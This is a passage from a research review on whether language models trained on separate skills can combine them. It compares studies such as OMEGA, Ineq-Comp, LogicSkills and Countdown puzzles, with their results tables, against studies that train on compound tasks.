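
Here ε is the average error rate on isolated tasks, and C measures how badly isolated practice covers the long task. Each context has a ratio, which is the average number of times it comes up in a correct solution divided by its share of isolated practice, and C is the largest of these ratios. C can't be smaller than T, and it equals T only when isolated practice contains the contexts in the same proportions that long tasks need. In that case, ten steps and a 5% error rate give a limit of 10 × 0.05 = 50%, a little above the 40% that independent errors would give.

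Poor coverage makes the limit much weaker. Suppose every ten-step task includes one awkward context, such as deleting the top item of a heap just after an insertion has rearranged it, but this context makes up only 1% of isolated practice. The ratio for it is 1 / 0.01 = 100. A model that always fails in that context and nowhere else scores 99% on isolated tasks and 0% on ten-step tasks. This is consistent with the formula, since 100 × 0.01 = 1.

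The string functions are a likely example. Yuan and colleagues used strings of 3 to 10 letters in the first stage. One of their functions wraps every letter in double angle brackets, which turns ten letters into fifty characters. The next function then receives a string far longer than any the model practised it on. This may explain why even the copy trained on pairs lost accuracy quickly as more functions were combined. It solved 64% of pairs, or about 80% per step, which would give 51% on three functions, but it solved 27%.

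Practising operations in isolation cannot teach a solver to handle branching. When two branches of a segment tree are both ready, the solver has to choose which to do next. An isolated task has only one operation, so it never includes that choice, and a solver could get every isolated task right and still choose badly.

Learning to solve compound tasks guarantees some competence at the parts, but only at parts that resemble first steps. The first step of a compound task is itself an isolated task, and if a mistake there always spoils the final answer, a model that solves 80% of compound tasks must get at least 80% of their first steps right.

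These results are worst-case limits and don't prove that isolated training must fail. They also assume that a model's error rate on a step depends only on the operation and its input, not on the rest of the prompt. The crowding that Li and colleagues measured in shared prompts suggests that this assumption is too generous, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it makes their guarantee optimistic.

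### Practising three steps, then solving four

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* measures the advantage of compound training. It reuses 24 of the string functions and adds ten routing rules, which determine what each step receives as input. For example, one rule passes on only the result of an earlier step, while another passes on the joined results of the first two steps.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct solutions to three-step problems. They then trained two copies with 300 steps of RL each, one on single modules (one function or rule at a time) and the other on three-step problems. They tested both on unseen combinations of four steps.

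| Training | Unseen four-step problems solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 4.8% | |
| Then RL on single modules | 14.8% | +10.0 points |
| Then RL on three-step problems | 42.6% | +37.8 points |

The supervised stage had shown both copies how steps fit together, including the one that then practised single modules, so the 27.8-point difference is more striking. But practising single modules still tripled the score, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model learns nothing about compound problems from the parts.

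As in the data-structure experiments, training on compound problems improved performance on their parts. A model that had seen only three-step problems in both stages scored 43.7 points higher on single functions after RL than before it. It did about as well on them as a model trained directly on single functions.

In another experiment, the researchers removed eight of the 24 functions from the RL stage, along with every problem that used them, and accuracy fell on problems that needed those functions. Restoring the functions as single exercises recovered part of the loss but helped little on the deeper problems. Restoring them inside combinations recovered much more. The pattern was the same when the researchers withheld a routing rule, although in that case short combinations helped more than long ones, perhaps because the rule is easier to pick out in a short solution.

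Yuan and colleagues showed that a model can join functions it has never practised joining, which suggests that part of the skill is general. But the removal experiment suggests that the rest is specific to each function, and that a model uses a function better in combinations after practising that function in combinations. For mathematics, this would mean that practising chains of algebra problems helps somewhat with chains that involve factorials, but less than including factorials in the practice chains would.

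### An early result from writing

The same pattern had appeared earlier, outside mathematics and without RL. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) used a test called Skill-Mix, in which a model writes a short passage on a given topic that displays several language skills at once, drawn from areas such as rhetoric, logic and common sense. A passage with k skills can have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model can't give each skill its own sentence.

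Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on about 14,000 passages written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills, and then asked the models to write passages showing more. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's success rate from 1% to 15% with four skills drawn from the whole list, and from 0% to 6% with five. The models also improved at combining skills that had appeared only in single-skill training passages. With three of these skills, LLaMA-2's success rate rose from 4% to 37% and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 8% to 49%. GPT-4 both wrote the training passages and graded the results, but the pattern was similar when Claude 3 Opus did the grading.

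They also trained copies of the models on single-skill passages only. LLaMA-2's score on single skills then rose from 52% to 87%, but it did no better on pairs of the literary and rhetorical skills used in training (15%, against 17% before). Mistral's score on such pairs rose from 18% to 43% with single-skill training, and to 65% when the training included pairs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mistral was already better at combining skills, so using each one more cleanly was enough to help it. This fits the idea that training skills in isolation works when weak individual skills hold a model back.

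### Is it only more practice?

A compound problem uses each skill several times, so a model that trains on compound problems may do better just because it has had more practice. This objection is strongest against the data-structure experiments. Each copy made 19,200 attempts, from 30 training steps of 128 problems with five attempts per problem. The isolated copy therefore performed about 19,200 operations, while the compound copy, with 5 to 10 operations per attempt, performed roughly 96,000 to 192,000. Extra practice could well explain part of the compound copy's lead, especially on long chains, where small gains in accuracy per step add up. It is a weaker explanation for the segment trees, because the isolated copy was already close to perfect on the individual operations.

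In the string experiments, the difference in practice was much smaller. Both RL copies trained on sets of 50,000 problems, and a pair uses two functions instead of one. The isolated copy had reached about 90% on single functions, so more practice could have added at most about 10 points there. Most of its failures on compound problems came from ignoring or misreading the nesting, which more practice on single functions wouldn't address. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a three-step problem gives three times as much practice as a single function. A copy with 300 steps of RL on three-step problems would naturally be compared with one given 900 steps on single modules.

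The writing study comes closest to such a comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA-2 on about 10,350 passages with one or two skills each, containing about 16,600 uses of a skill in total. They trained another copy on a random 8,000 passages with one, two or three skills each, containing about 15,700 uses. The second copy trained on less data but scored higher at every level: 66% against 51% with two skills, 30% against 17% with three and 11% against 1% with four. Both copies trained for 4,000 steps, so the second saw about a fifth more uses of a skill per step. That advantage is small compared with the fivefold to tenfold difference in the data-structure experiments. The exact gaps are uncertain because Zhao and colleagues did not repeat their runs.

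A more serious rival explanation is difficulty. RL learns from the contrast between successful and failed attempts, and little contrast remains once a model solves nearly every single-function problem. Yuan and colleagues even discarded problems on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all 16 failed. Problems that paired two functions kept producing a mixture of successes and failures, so the model kept learning from them. Compound problems might therefore help partly because they are harder, and not only because they combine skills. Comparing them with single-skill problems of equal difficulty, such as one function applied to a fifty-character string, would test this.

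## The view that skills learned apart rarely combine

Some researchers expect training on separate skills to improve each skill on its own type of problem but barely help with problems that combine them. Sun and colleagues, who built the *OMEGA* benchmark, wrote in a 2025 blog post that success on separate skills "does not readily transfer to compositional tasks". People who favour training on combined problems would agree, but the *OMEGA* team also suspects that adding such problems to the training data would fix particular failures while hiding a deeper weakness.

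The failure can be severe even when a task uses the skills one after another. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) found this with chess positions, which can be written in FEN, a one-line text notation, or as an ASCII board, a grid of characters. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on separate exercises in turning FEN into a board, reasoning on a board, and turning a board back into FEN. When the task required all three in a row, the model's answers almost never matched the correct one exactly. A model trained on the whole sequence got 91% right.

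### Fusing two skills

*OMEGA* is a harder test because its combined problems are integrated. Sun and colleagues wrote 40 templates, programs that each produce endless variations on one type of question and compute the answers. The templates cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. For each test, the researchers chose two templates and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 fairly easy problems from each. They used GRPO, a form of RL in which the model attempts each problem many times (64 here) and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. No training problem needed both skills.

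One pair joins greatest common divisors (GCDs) with the roots of polynomials:

| Stage | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training, GCDs | Highest common factor of 21385 and 2961 | 329 |
| Training, roots | Real roots of −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 | 3, 5 and −4/9 |
| Test | GCD of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 | x² + 1 |

Both polynomials are divisible by x² + 1, which has no real roots. An obvious way to use both skills is to find the real roots of each polynomial and look for shared ones, but this misses that factor. The only real root of the first is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so a solver who stops there will wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor.

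The solver needs to carry a method over from whole numbers. Euclid's algorithm finds the GCD of two numbers by dividing one by the other, keeping the remainder and repeating. The same procedure works on polynomials. Dividing the first polynomial by the second leaves 4x³ − x² + 4x − 1, and the next division leaves a multiple of x² + 1, which divides everything before it. A model that had learned to find GCDs by splitting numbers into primes would have no such procedure to carry over. (The blog post describes this pair as a chain, in which the model computes a GCD and then uses it in a root-finding problem, but the example in the paper is not a chain.)

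RL worked well on most of the separate skills, often raising accuracy above 69%. Accuracy rose by nearly 70 points from 13% on polygon rotation, where the model has to lay a rotated copy of a polygon and its diagonals over the original and count the pieces. It rose less, from 6% to 22%, on pattern matching, where the model has to work out the average number of times a letter pattern appears in a randomly formed word.

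The gain was about 6 points or less on most of the combined problems, and there was none on problems combining GCDs with polynomial roots. By comparison, RL added 38 points on average when the test problems matched the training problems in type and difficulty, and 19 points when they were of the same type but somewhat harder. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model specialised in mathematics.

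The results for one pair of skills seem to support this view less strongly on closer inspection. Training on polygon rotation and pattern matching was meant to prepare the model to count the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon. RL raised the score on such problems from 5% to 20%. After training, the model was right about 80% of the time on rotation but only 22% on patterns, which multiply to about 18%. The comparison is loose, since the rectangle problems don't contain copies of the training problems. Still, the combined score is no lower than one would expect from a model that had mastered only one of the parts.

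The training problems also may not have covered everything the test required. Sun and colleagues reason that counting rectangles in a fixed direction is the same problem as counting letter patterns, since both reduce to choosing pairs from a row. But noticing that resemblance is arguably a skill in itself, and neither template requires it.

Other test problems barely use the trained skills. In one, a circle of radius 4 moves with its centre on the curve (t, t²), and the task is to find when it first touches the x-axis. The centre has to be at height 4, so t² = 4 and t = 2. The model was trained on multi-step circle constructions and on counting the intersections of complicated graphs, but it could solve this problem without being good at either. A small gain on problems like this is weak evidence about whether models can combine the two skills.

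### Swapping one skill for another

The researchers then tested whether the choice of training skills mattered for the two combinations that had gained most from RL. They replaced one or both skills with others, retrained the model and gave it the same combined problems. Before RL, the model solved 5% of the polygon problems and 30% of the matrix problems.

| Combined test | Skills in training | After RL |
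|---|---|---|
| Polygons and patterns | Polygon rotation, pattern matching (original pair) | 20% |
| Polygons and patterns | Polygon rotation, distributing letters into boxes | 10% |
| Polygons and patterns | General plane geometry, pattern matching | 7% |
| Polygons and patterns | GCDs, linear equations | 2% |
| Matrices and arrangements | Matrix rank, chance that no letter keeps its place (original pair) | 38% |
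| Matrices and arrangements | Matrix rank, pattern matching | 35% |
| Matrices and arrangements | GCDs, chance that no letter keeps its place | 29% |
| Matrices and arrangements | GCDs, linear equations | 12% |

The original pairs gained 15 and 7.5 points. Replacing one skill cut the gain to between −1 and 5 points, and replacing both made the model worse than before training. Sun and colleagues conclude that RL can teach a model to combine skills, but only if the skills are conceptually close and training has reinforced them enough. They thus accept much of the view that learning the parts can be enough. Gorceix and colleagues similarly found that their algebra drills helped only if they closely matched the form of the word problems.

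Each combined test had only 20 to 50 problems, so one problem was worth 2 to 5 points, and the gap between 7% and 10% could be a single problem. Choosing the two best combinations also makes it more likely that luck inflated their gains. The fall from 30% to 12% is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that RL on unrelated topics can damage abilities the model already had.

Training did similar damage in a related test in *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues trained the model to find the rank of a matrix of numbers, meaning how many of its rows are independent of one another. The standard method simplifies the matrix row by row, and the model's accuracy on this type of problem rose by 56 points. They then tested it on matrices whose structure allows a shortcut. For example, if the entries alternate between 1 and 0 like the squares of a chessboard, every row is one of two patterns, so the rank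 is 2 however large the matrix is. Accuracy on these problems fell from 70% to 40%. The researchers think RL had entrenched the familiar method at the expense of alternatives.

### Practising combined proofs

The *OMEGA* experiments deliberately leave out combined examples, so they can't show whether including them would help. Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) included them in *Ineq-Comp*. They had reason for optimism because two of them, Haoyu Zhao and Sanjeev Arora, had also worked on the Skill-Mix study, where practice at combining writing skills had carried over.

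*Ineq-Comp* uses formal proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. It starts from 75 fairly simple seed inequalities. One seed is that xyz ≤ 1 when x, y and z are positive and add up to 3. This follows from the AM-GM inequality, by which the average of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean (here, the cube root of xyz).

The researchers made two variants of each seed. A doubled problem repeats the seed with new variables and joins the copies, usually by multiplying them. For example, if a, b and c also add up to 3, the task is to prove that xyzabc ≤ 1. A person would prove the seed twice and multiply the results. A substituted problem replaces the variables with simple expressions, such as their squares.

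Models that write Lean proofs did badly on these variants. Goedel-Prover-SFT proved 60% of the AM-GM seeds within 3,200 attempts but only 4% of the doubled problems. One likely reason is that most of the models rely on a Lean command called nlinarith, which tries to derive the whole inequality from facts such as "squares are never negative". Doubling the number of variables makes that search much harder, unless the model first splits the problem in two. OpenAI's o3 reliably split similar problems into their parts in ordinary language, so the main obstacle seems to be writing the formal proof.

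Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-SFT on combined problems built from the 25 AM-GM seeds. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote the proofs with the seed proofs in its prompt, and the researchers kept only the new proofs that Lean accepted. The main text reports about 8,000 of these. The appendix reports about 4,000, mixed with 5,000 examples from the prover's original training data to preserve its general ability.

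The table shows the share of problems solved within 3,200 attempts, before and after this training. The Cauchy problems rely on another standard inequality, and the last group covers several other methods. The new combined training data included neither group.

| Source of the problems | Seeds | Doubled | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-GM (in training) | 60% → 92% | 4% → 64% | 24% → 28% |
| Cauchy (held out) | 40% → 44% | 32% → 32% | 28% → 28% |
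| Other methods (held out) | 48% → 40% | 24% → 20% | 36% → 20% |

(The main text gives 56% instead of 64% for the doubled AM-GM problems.)

The model learned to handle doubled problems built from the seeds it had practised, but there was no sign that it had learned to split doubled problems in general. Even the AM-GM gain came partly from getting better at the seeds, because the model's score on the AM-GM seeds also rose by 32 points.

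The Cauchy row is less informative than it looks because the untrained prover could prove only 40% of those seeds and already proved 32% of the doubled versions, so a better way of splitting problems had little room to help. There was room when the model had only 32 attempts per problem, but its scores fell after training, from 35% to 30% on the Cauchy seeds and from 12% to 8% on the doubled versions. Scores also fell in the last row, where there was plenty of room to improve.

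This experiment is evidence against the hope, held by those who favour compound training, that training on some combinations will help with others. It provides little evidence about isolated training. Two differences from the string experiments of Yuan and colleagues could explain why they found transfer and Zhao and colleagues did not. The string model had already learned every function in the test and was trained with RL to combine them. The prover could not reliably prove the new seeds and was trained by imitation, which also transferred poorly in the string study.

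In a separate test, the prompt included the seed's full proof, so models only had to adapt it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this did not close the gap, but the results vary widely. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with 128 attempts per problem, the score on doubled Cauchy problems rose from about 33% to 84%, while the score on doubled AM-GM problems stayed below 20% even with the proof.

### Logic exercises that did not help with arguments

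In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) looked for transfer between three exercises that logic courses teach together. In symbolisation, the model translates a sentence into a formula, so that "all raths are uffish" becomes ∀x(Fx → Gx). In countermodel construction, it shows that an argument fails by describing a small world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, it can refute "all F are G, and a is G, so a is F" with a world of two objects that are both G, where only one is F and a is the other. In validity assessment, the model is given several premises and picks out which of six conclusions must follow.

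A careful way to judge whether an argument is valid is to translate its premises into symbols and then look for a countermodel, so practising those skills ought to help. Rabern and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100,000 symbolisation examples, 100,000 countermodel examples, or both. They tested each version on 300 new problems of every kind.

| Training | Symbolisation | Countermodels | Validity |
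|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Symbolisation | 95.0% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| Countermodels | 4.3% | 23.0% | 32.0% |
| Both | 95.7% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

The model became excellent at symbolisation, but its validity score rose by only 3 points, which could be due to chance on 300 problems. Training on both skills lowered the validity score by 15 points, which looks like evidence that learning the separate skills made the model worse at the combined task.

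Most of that drop came from responses that never chose an answer. The original model picked one of the six options in 97.3% of its responses, but the model trained on both skills did so in only 61.0%. Its other responses often copied out the options or produced long chains of repetitive logical steps. Among the responses that did choose, accuracy was 37.7% before training and 35.0% after. If the trained model had chosen an option as often as the original, with the same 35.0% accuracy, it would have scored about 34%, so the failure to choose accounts for nearly 13 of the 15 points.

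The training mix probably caused the drop. It contained no validity problems or general instructions, so the model carried the format of its exercises into a task that needed a different kind of answer. Gorceix and colleagues had guarded against this in their algebra experiments by mixing in general questions and answers. The drop is therefore evidence that the model lost a habit of answering, but it is little evidence about whether the model's logical judgement got worse.

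One reason for the lack of improvement may be that the model had not learned both parts, since it built a correct countermodel only 23% of the time. Another is that models may not judge validity the way a logic course teaches. GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity but only 10.0% on countermodels, so it evidently reached the right answers some other way. Practising a skill can't help much with a task if the model's method doesn't use that skill.

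### Arithmetic subskills that interfere

These failures may occur because a model doesn't store skills as separate tools that it can combine. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) examined this by training small models, mostly of about 10 million parameters, from scratch on arithmetic and tracking when they learned each part of a task.

One task was adding four numbers of up to three digits, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. A person starts with the units, because each column's carry affects the next. The models learned the digits of the answer in the opposite order, from thousands to units, even when the researchers made them write the units first to match the human method.

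Zhao and colleagues trace this order to statistical clues in the training data. If one of the numbers begins with 9, the total is likely to be larger, so a number's leading digit helps predict the thousands digit of the answer. A number's units digit alone doesn't help predict the units digit of the total, because the other three numbers are random. It helps once the model can estimate the carry from the units column, which narrows that column's total to a range of ten. To test this account, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit. Accuracy on most of the lower digits then stayed close to chance, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps.

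On other tasks, the models learned several subskills at once, and these interfered with each other. When comparing two four-digit numbers, a model first learned to look at the thousands digits. It then began to learn when to answer "equal", and for a while it got worse at pairs such as 5293 and 7293, presumably because three matching digits made them look equal. The interference later disappeared.

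In sorting, some of the interference lasted. Suppose a list contains 6589 and 6682. 6589 is smaller because of its hundreds digit, but its last digit is larger. Sometimes a model swapped the last digits and wrote 6582 and 6689, which are in the right order but were never in the list. Errors that mixed digits from different numbers occurred in 6.63% of cases where the digits conflicted, compared with 3.61% where they agreed.

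The models did not learn addition in the order humans do, even when they were larger (20 and 100 million parameters), started from Pythia-1B (a pretrained model with about a billion parameters), or were trained to write out their working by place value.

The study supports the pessimistic view only indirectly, because its models learned every subskill from complete problems rather than in isolation. The lasting interference in sorting was also small. The study is useful mainly because it shows that the skills a teacher would list may not be the ones a model learns. If so, a training set with one exercise per textbook skill might strengthen overlapping cues that conflict when a problem needs several skills.

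Zhao and colleagues also added up to six extra purchases to grade-school word problems and tested ten open language models. Accuracy fell as the sums grew longer, and a common mistake was to leave out a term or count it twice. These mistakes resemble the mixing errors, but they are a failure of length generalisation, and losing track of a long list would explain them as well.

### Small models, little data and no practice at combining

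A common reply to these results is that the models were too small. The training experiments used models with 10 million to about 8 billion parameters, and larger models do much better on some of the same tests. OpenAI's o3 scored at least 95% on all three logic skills. The strongest models of 2026 solve mathematics far beyond anything in these benchmarks. But such models have trained on enormous mixtures of single-skill and combined problems, so we can't tell from their scores whether they could combine skills they had only learned separately.

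Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. *OMEGA* used 500 problems per skill, while Yuan and colleagues used 50,000 string problems for RL. A model that gets 22% on pattern matching hasn't learned the skill, and more training might have changed that. The sudden jump in Sun and colleagues' code experiments also came only after a long stretch with almost no reward. More data is not a complete answer, though, because the logic model mastered symbolisation after 100,000 examples and its validity score still barely improved.

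The most important reply to this view is that the *OMEGA*, chess and logic experiments gave the models no practice at combining skills, so people who favour compound training would have predicted the failures. *STaD* (2026), a study of where models get stuck in multi-step problems, reports that models often fail because of how skills interact, even when they can handle each skill separately. It recommends generating training data for combinations of skills instead of individual skills. The chess experiment supports the case for compound training most clearly, because a copy of the model trained on the whole task succeeded. *OMEGA* had no such copy, so it is unclear whether a 7-billion-parameter model could have learned to solve the fused problems even with direct practice. That practice might also have to begin before RL, as in *Select and Improve*, where RL lengthened chains only after supervised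 training had introduced them.

Some of the *OMEGA* problems may also need a skill that neither template teaches, as KD-trees did in the experiments of He and colleagues. The polynomial GCD may be one such problem. The main step in its solution is dividing one long polynomial by another, which neither template requires. Finding a cubic's roots usually involves dividing it by a simple factor such as x − 3, and finding the GCD of two integers involves no polynomials.

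## Does the kind of combination decide whether transfer happens?

The evidence for the three views comes largely from different kinds of combined problem. The best evidence that learning the parts can be enough comes from short string tasks and bouncing-ball programs. The case for practising combination comes from nested functions and data structures, and the most discouraging results come from *OMEGA*. Each view might be right about its own kind of problem, which would fit the distinction Sun and colleagues draw between structural and strategic combinations.

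The kind of combination doesn't neatly predict the results, though. The chess task was a simple chain of three steps, and isolated training still failed on it. A doubled inequality only has to be split in two, yet Zhao and colleagues found that even DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, one of the more robust provers, showed a 20% drop on combined inequalities. These studies also differ in their models, training methods and amounts of data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the kind of combination. A few studies vary the kind of combination more deliberately.

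### Two problems in one prompt

The loosest combination is two tasks that don't depend on each other. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) tested models on small word tasks, such as capitalising a word or putting a verb in the past tense, with worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Models did well when the input had two separate segments that each needed one skill. Results were mixed when the skills had to be used in sequence.

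Li and colleagues found that harder tasks can interfere with each other even when they are independent. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired 500 competition problems so that the second never needed the answer to the first. Eight reasoning models of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters solved both problems in one attempt 8.2% of the time on average. The two solutions shared a limit of 10,240 tokens, which probably explains some of the failures.

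In another test, four of these models worked on the second problem in a separate step. They solved it 36.2% of the time when the prompt left out the first problem, and 57.2% when it included the first answer, which was mathematically useless for solving the second. The prompts' instructions also differed, so the wording may account for the gap. This 21-point gap has nothing to do with combining problems, but it is as large as many of the gaps that researchers attribute to combining.

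Xiao and Zhao tested 14 models on pairs of logically linked problems, using one handmade dataset and two generated ones. They say the link leaves the mathematical essence of the problems unchanged, and they interpret the drop in accuracy as a limit on compositional generalisation. Some of that drop may come from crowding instead. Because they tested models that were already trained, their result also doesn't show that training on the parts fails to help.

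### The shape of a Countdown solution

The Countdown study by Park and colleagues keeps the skills and the length of the problem fixed while varying how the steps fit together. Each solution forms a tree. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3):

```
    ÷
   / \
  8   −
     / \
    3   ÷
       / \
      8   3
```

The calculation runs from the bottom of the tree up: 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3, then 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, then 8 ÷ (1/3) = 24. The division at the top has one number on its left and three on its right, so the tree is right-heavy. The solution 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 = 16 is left-heavy, and (3 + 5) × (9 − 6) = 24 is balanced.

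These expressions are all easy to check, but finding them takes different kinds of planning. For the balanced one, the solver can split 24 into 8 × 3 and make each factor from two numbers. The solver can work out the left-heavy one while writing it, going from 4 to 12 to 16. For the right-heavy one, the solver has to write "8 ÷" before writing the three-number expression that must equal 1/3. Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck.

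After RL training on about 419,000 puzzles with three or four numbers, covering 114 patterns, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters could all solve longer puzzles. Within 32 attempts, they solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles, up from 2–8% before training, and 41–45% of six-number puzzles. On single attempts, they solved only 36–46% of five-number puzzles and 10–18% of six-number puzzles.

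To test new combinations, Park and colleagues trained the smallest model without the pattern A/B + C or 14 related four-number patterns. They then gave it 1,024 attempts at each of ten puzzles per pattern. The share of attempts at the A/B + C puzzles that used that pattern correctly rose from about 1% before training to about 55% after. For A/B + C/D the share rose from 0.2% to 70%, but for (A/B + C)/D it reached only 0.2%. Some puzzles may have other solutions, so a low share doesn't always mean the model failed to solve them.

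This is good evidence of compositional generalisation, but the new patterns were close to familiar ones. The training data contained A/B − C, which differs from A/B + C by one operation. In a harder test that withheld a random half of the patterns, the smallest model solved 68% of four-number puzzles per attempt, compared with 82% after training on every pattern.

The table shows how often the models were right on four-number puzzles, grouped by the shape of the pattern they used. It includes only patterns whose final operation is subtraction or division, because a sum or product can always be reordered to put its longer part first.

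| Final operation | Shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction | Left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | Right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |
| Division | Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division | Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Balanced trees were the easiest in every column, and the models learned them first. Park and colleagues describe a persistent weakness on right-heavy trees, but the final scores show it clearly only in the smallest model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on right-heavy subtraction than on left-heavy, and its right-heavy division scores varied widely between its three runs.

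Two further experiments help explain the order of learning. In one, the 3-billion-parameter model had to write each operation before both of its inputs, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))), so every shape required planning ahead. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy trees mostly disappeared, as the lookahead explanation predicts. In the other, the smallest model learned by imitating bare answers instead of through RL. It became moderately reliable on right-heavy four-number trees first and on balanced ones last, so how hard a shape is to learn depends partly on how the model is trained.

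A model may also need to train on the awkward shapes to learn at all. The puzzles gave a small reward for correct formatting, and the smaller models tended to learn only that. When Park and colleagues removed all the right-heavy subtraction and division patterns from training, none of three runs with the smallest model got beyond formatting.

The results seem to contradict those of He and colleagues, who found branching tasks the hardest of their three dependency levels. A balanced Countdown tree also branches and merges, but with four numbers it is only two steps deep, and its halves are close together in the text. A segment tree over a long list, by contrast, requires the model to retrieve summaries from much earlier. The distance between dependent steps may matter more than branching.

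Formal proofs provide weaker evidence. Park and colleagues examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B on theorems whose proofs split into two subtasks. In the prover's supervised training data, 35% of such proofs were right-heavy, meaning that most of the work was in the second subtask. After RL, 29% of the prover's own proofs of theorems from that data were right-heavy. Park and colleagues had no access to the model before RL, and a preference for one shape of proof doesn't show that the model can't write another.

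### The same method or the same topic

Besides tree shape, which concerns how steps fit together, studies differ in how closely the training problems resemble the test. This resemblance can be measured in at least two ways. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on the same topic with practice on the same method.

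Their first dataset crosses two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two methods. Invariant reasoning involves finding a quantity that the allowed moves can't change. For example, if each move flips two coins, an even number of heads stays even. Double counting involves finding an unknown by counting the same things in two ways, such as counting handshakes by person and then by pair.

If the test is probability problems solved with invariants, one copy of a model trains on combinatorics problems that use invariants (same method), and another trains on probability problems that use double counting (same topic). Each of the four groups takes a turn as the test, so every training set serves once as the same-method set and once as the same-topic set. A training set that is better overall therefore can't cause the average difference between same-method and same-topic training.

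Goudarzi and colleagues trained five base models with SFT on 450 worked solutions from one group at a time, with three runs per model. They then repeated the experiment with 180 training problems per group. This time the topics were number theory and geometry, and the methods were complement counting (counting what you don't want and subtracting it from the total) and the pigeonhole principle (with more items than boxes, some box holds at least two). The table gives the average change from the base model in percentage points.

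| Model | Same method (first dataset) | Same topic (first dataset) | Same method (second dataset) | Same topic (second dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +9.9 | −6.3 | +4.0 | −11.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | +14.4 | +4.0 | +18.1 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | +17.3 | +7.1 | +17.7 | +3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.5 | +2.4 | +13.1 | +1.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +10.9 | +2.8 | +14.9 | +1.9 |

The same-method copies did better than the same-topic copies in all 40 pairings of a model with a test group, by an average of 10.8 points in the first dataset and 14.3 in the second. The same-topic problems were worded more like the test problems, so superficial resemblance doesn't explain the lead. In a single-run check on the first dataset, raising the number of examples from 150 to 450 widened the lead from 7.5 to 11.4 points, while the same-topic gain stayed at about 2 points.

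The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. All the models except Qwen started close to zero, so much of their gain may come from learning to produce usable answers to a type of question. The lead was also uneven, at 15 to 36 points on pigeonhole problems but only 1 to 10 on complement problems. The answer to a pigeonhole question is often the smallest number that guarantees something, and a model can learn the matching formula without learning the principle. A single model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote all the problems, which makes repeated templates more likely.

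The result suggests choosing helper concepts based on the target problem's solution instead of its subject heading. A model that must count the factors of 2 in C(1000,500) would probably gain more from finding how many zeros end 1000! than from computing small combinations. Finding the zeros means counting multiples of 5, 25, 125 and 625 (200 + 40 + 8 + 1 = 249), and the target needs the same method with powers of 2. *OMEGA*'s skill swaps also suggest this, since replacing polygon rotation with general plane geometry removed most of the gain on polygon problems.

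The advice is an extrapolation, because Goudarzi and colleagues trained on whole worked problems, not on single building blocks. They also didn't test combining directly, since they trained no copy of the model on both neighbours of a test group. For probability problems that use invariants, for example, the neighbours could be combinatorics problems that use invariants and probability problems that use double counting. If a copy trained on both beat the same-method copy on the test group, it would show that the model had combined the method from one set of problems with the topic from the other.

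### Finding the idea and using it

A model trained on the right method still has to recognise when a problem needs it. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, tried to measure this ability separately. They use "mathematical primitive" to mean the key observation that makes a problem solvable, rather than a building block. For example, the primitive for counting the factors of 2 in C(1000,500) would be that subtraction is enough.

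They took 182 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. GPT-5.4 drafted the key idea for each problem from its solution, and three people with graduate training in mathematics reviewed the drafts. The test covers four abilities:

- Discovery is stating the key idea from the problem alone.
- Generation is solving the problem without help.
- Digestion is stating the key idea after reading a correct solution.
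- Execution is solving the problem when the prompt supplies the key idea.

| Model | Discovery | Generation | Digestion | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 67.0% | 100.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.3% | 50.5% | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7% | 52.7% | 92.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6% | 26.4% | 70.9% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.1% | 13.2% | 48.9% | 32.4% |

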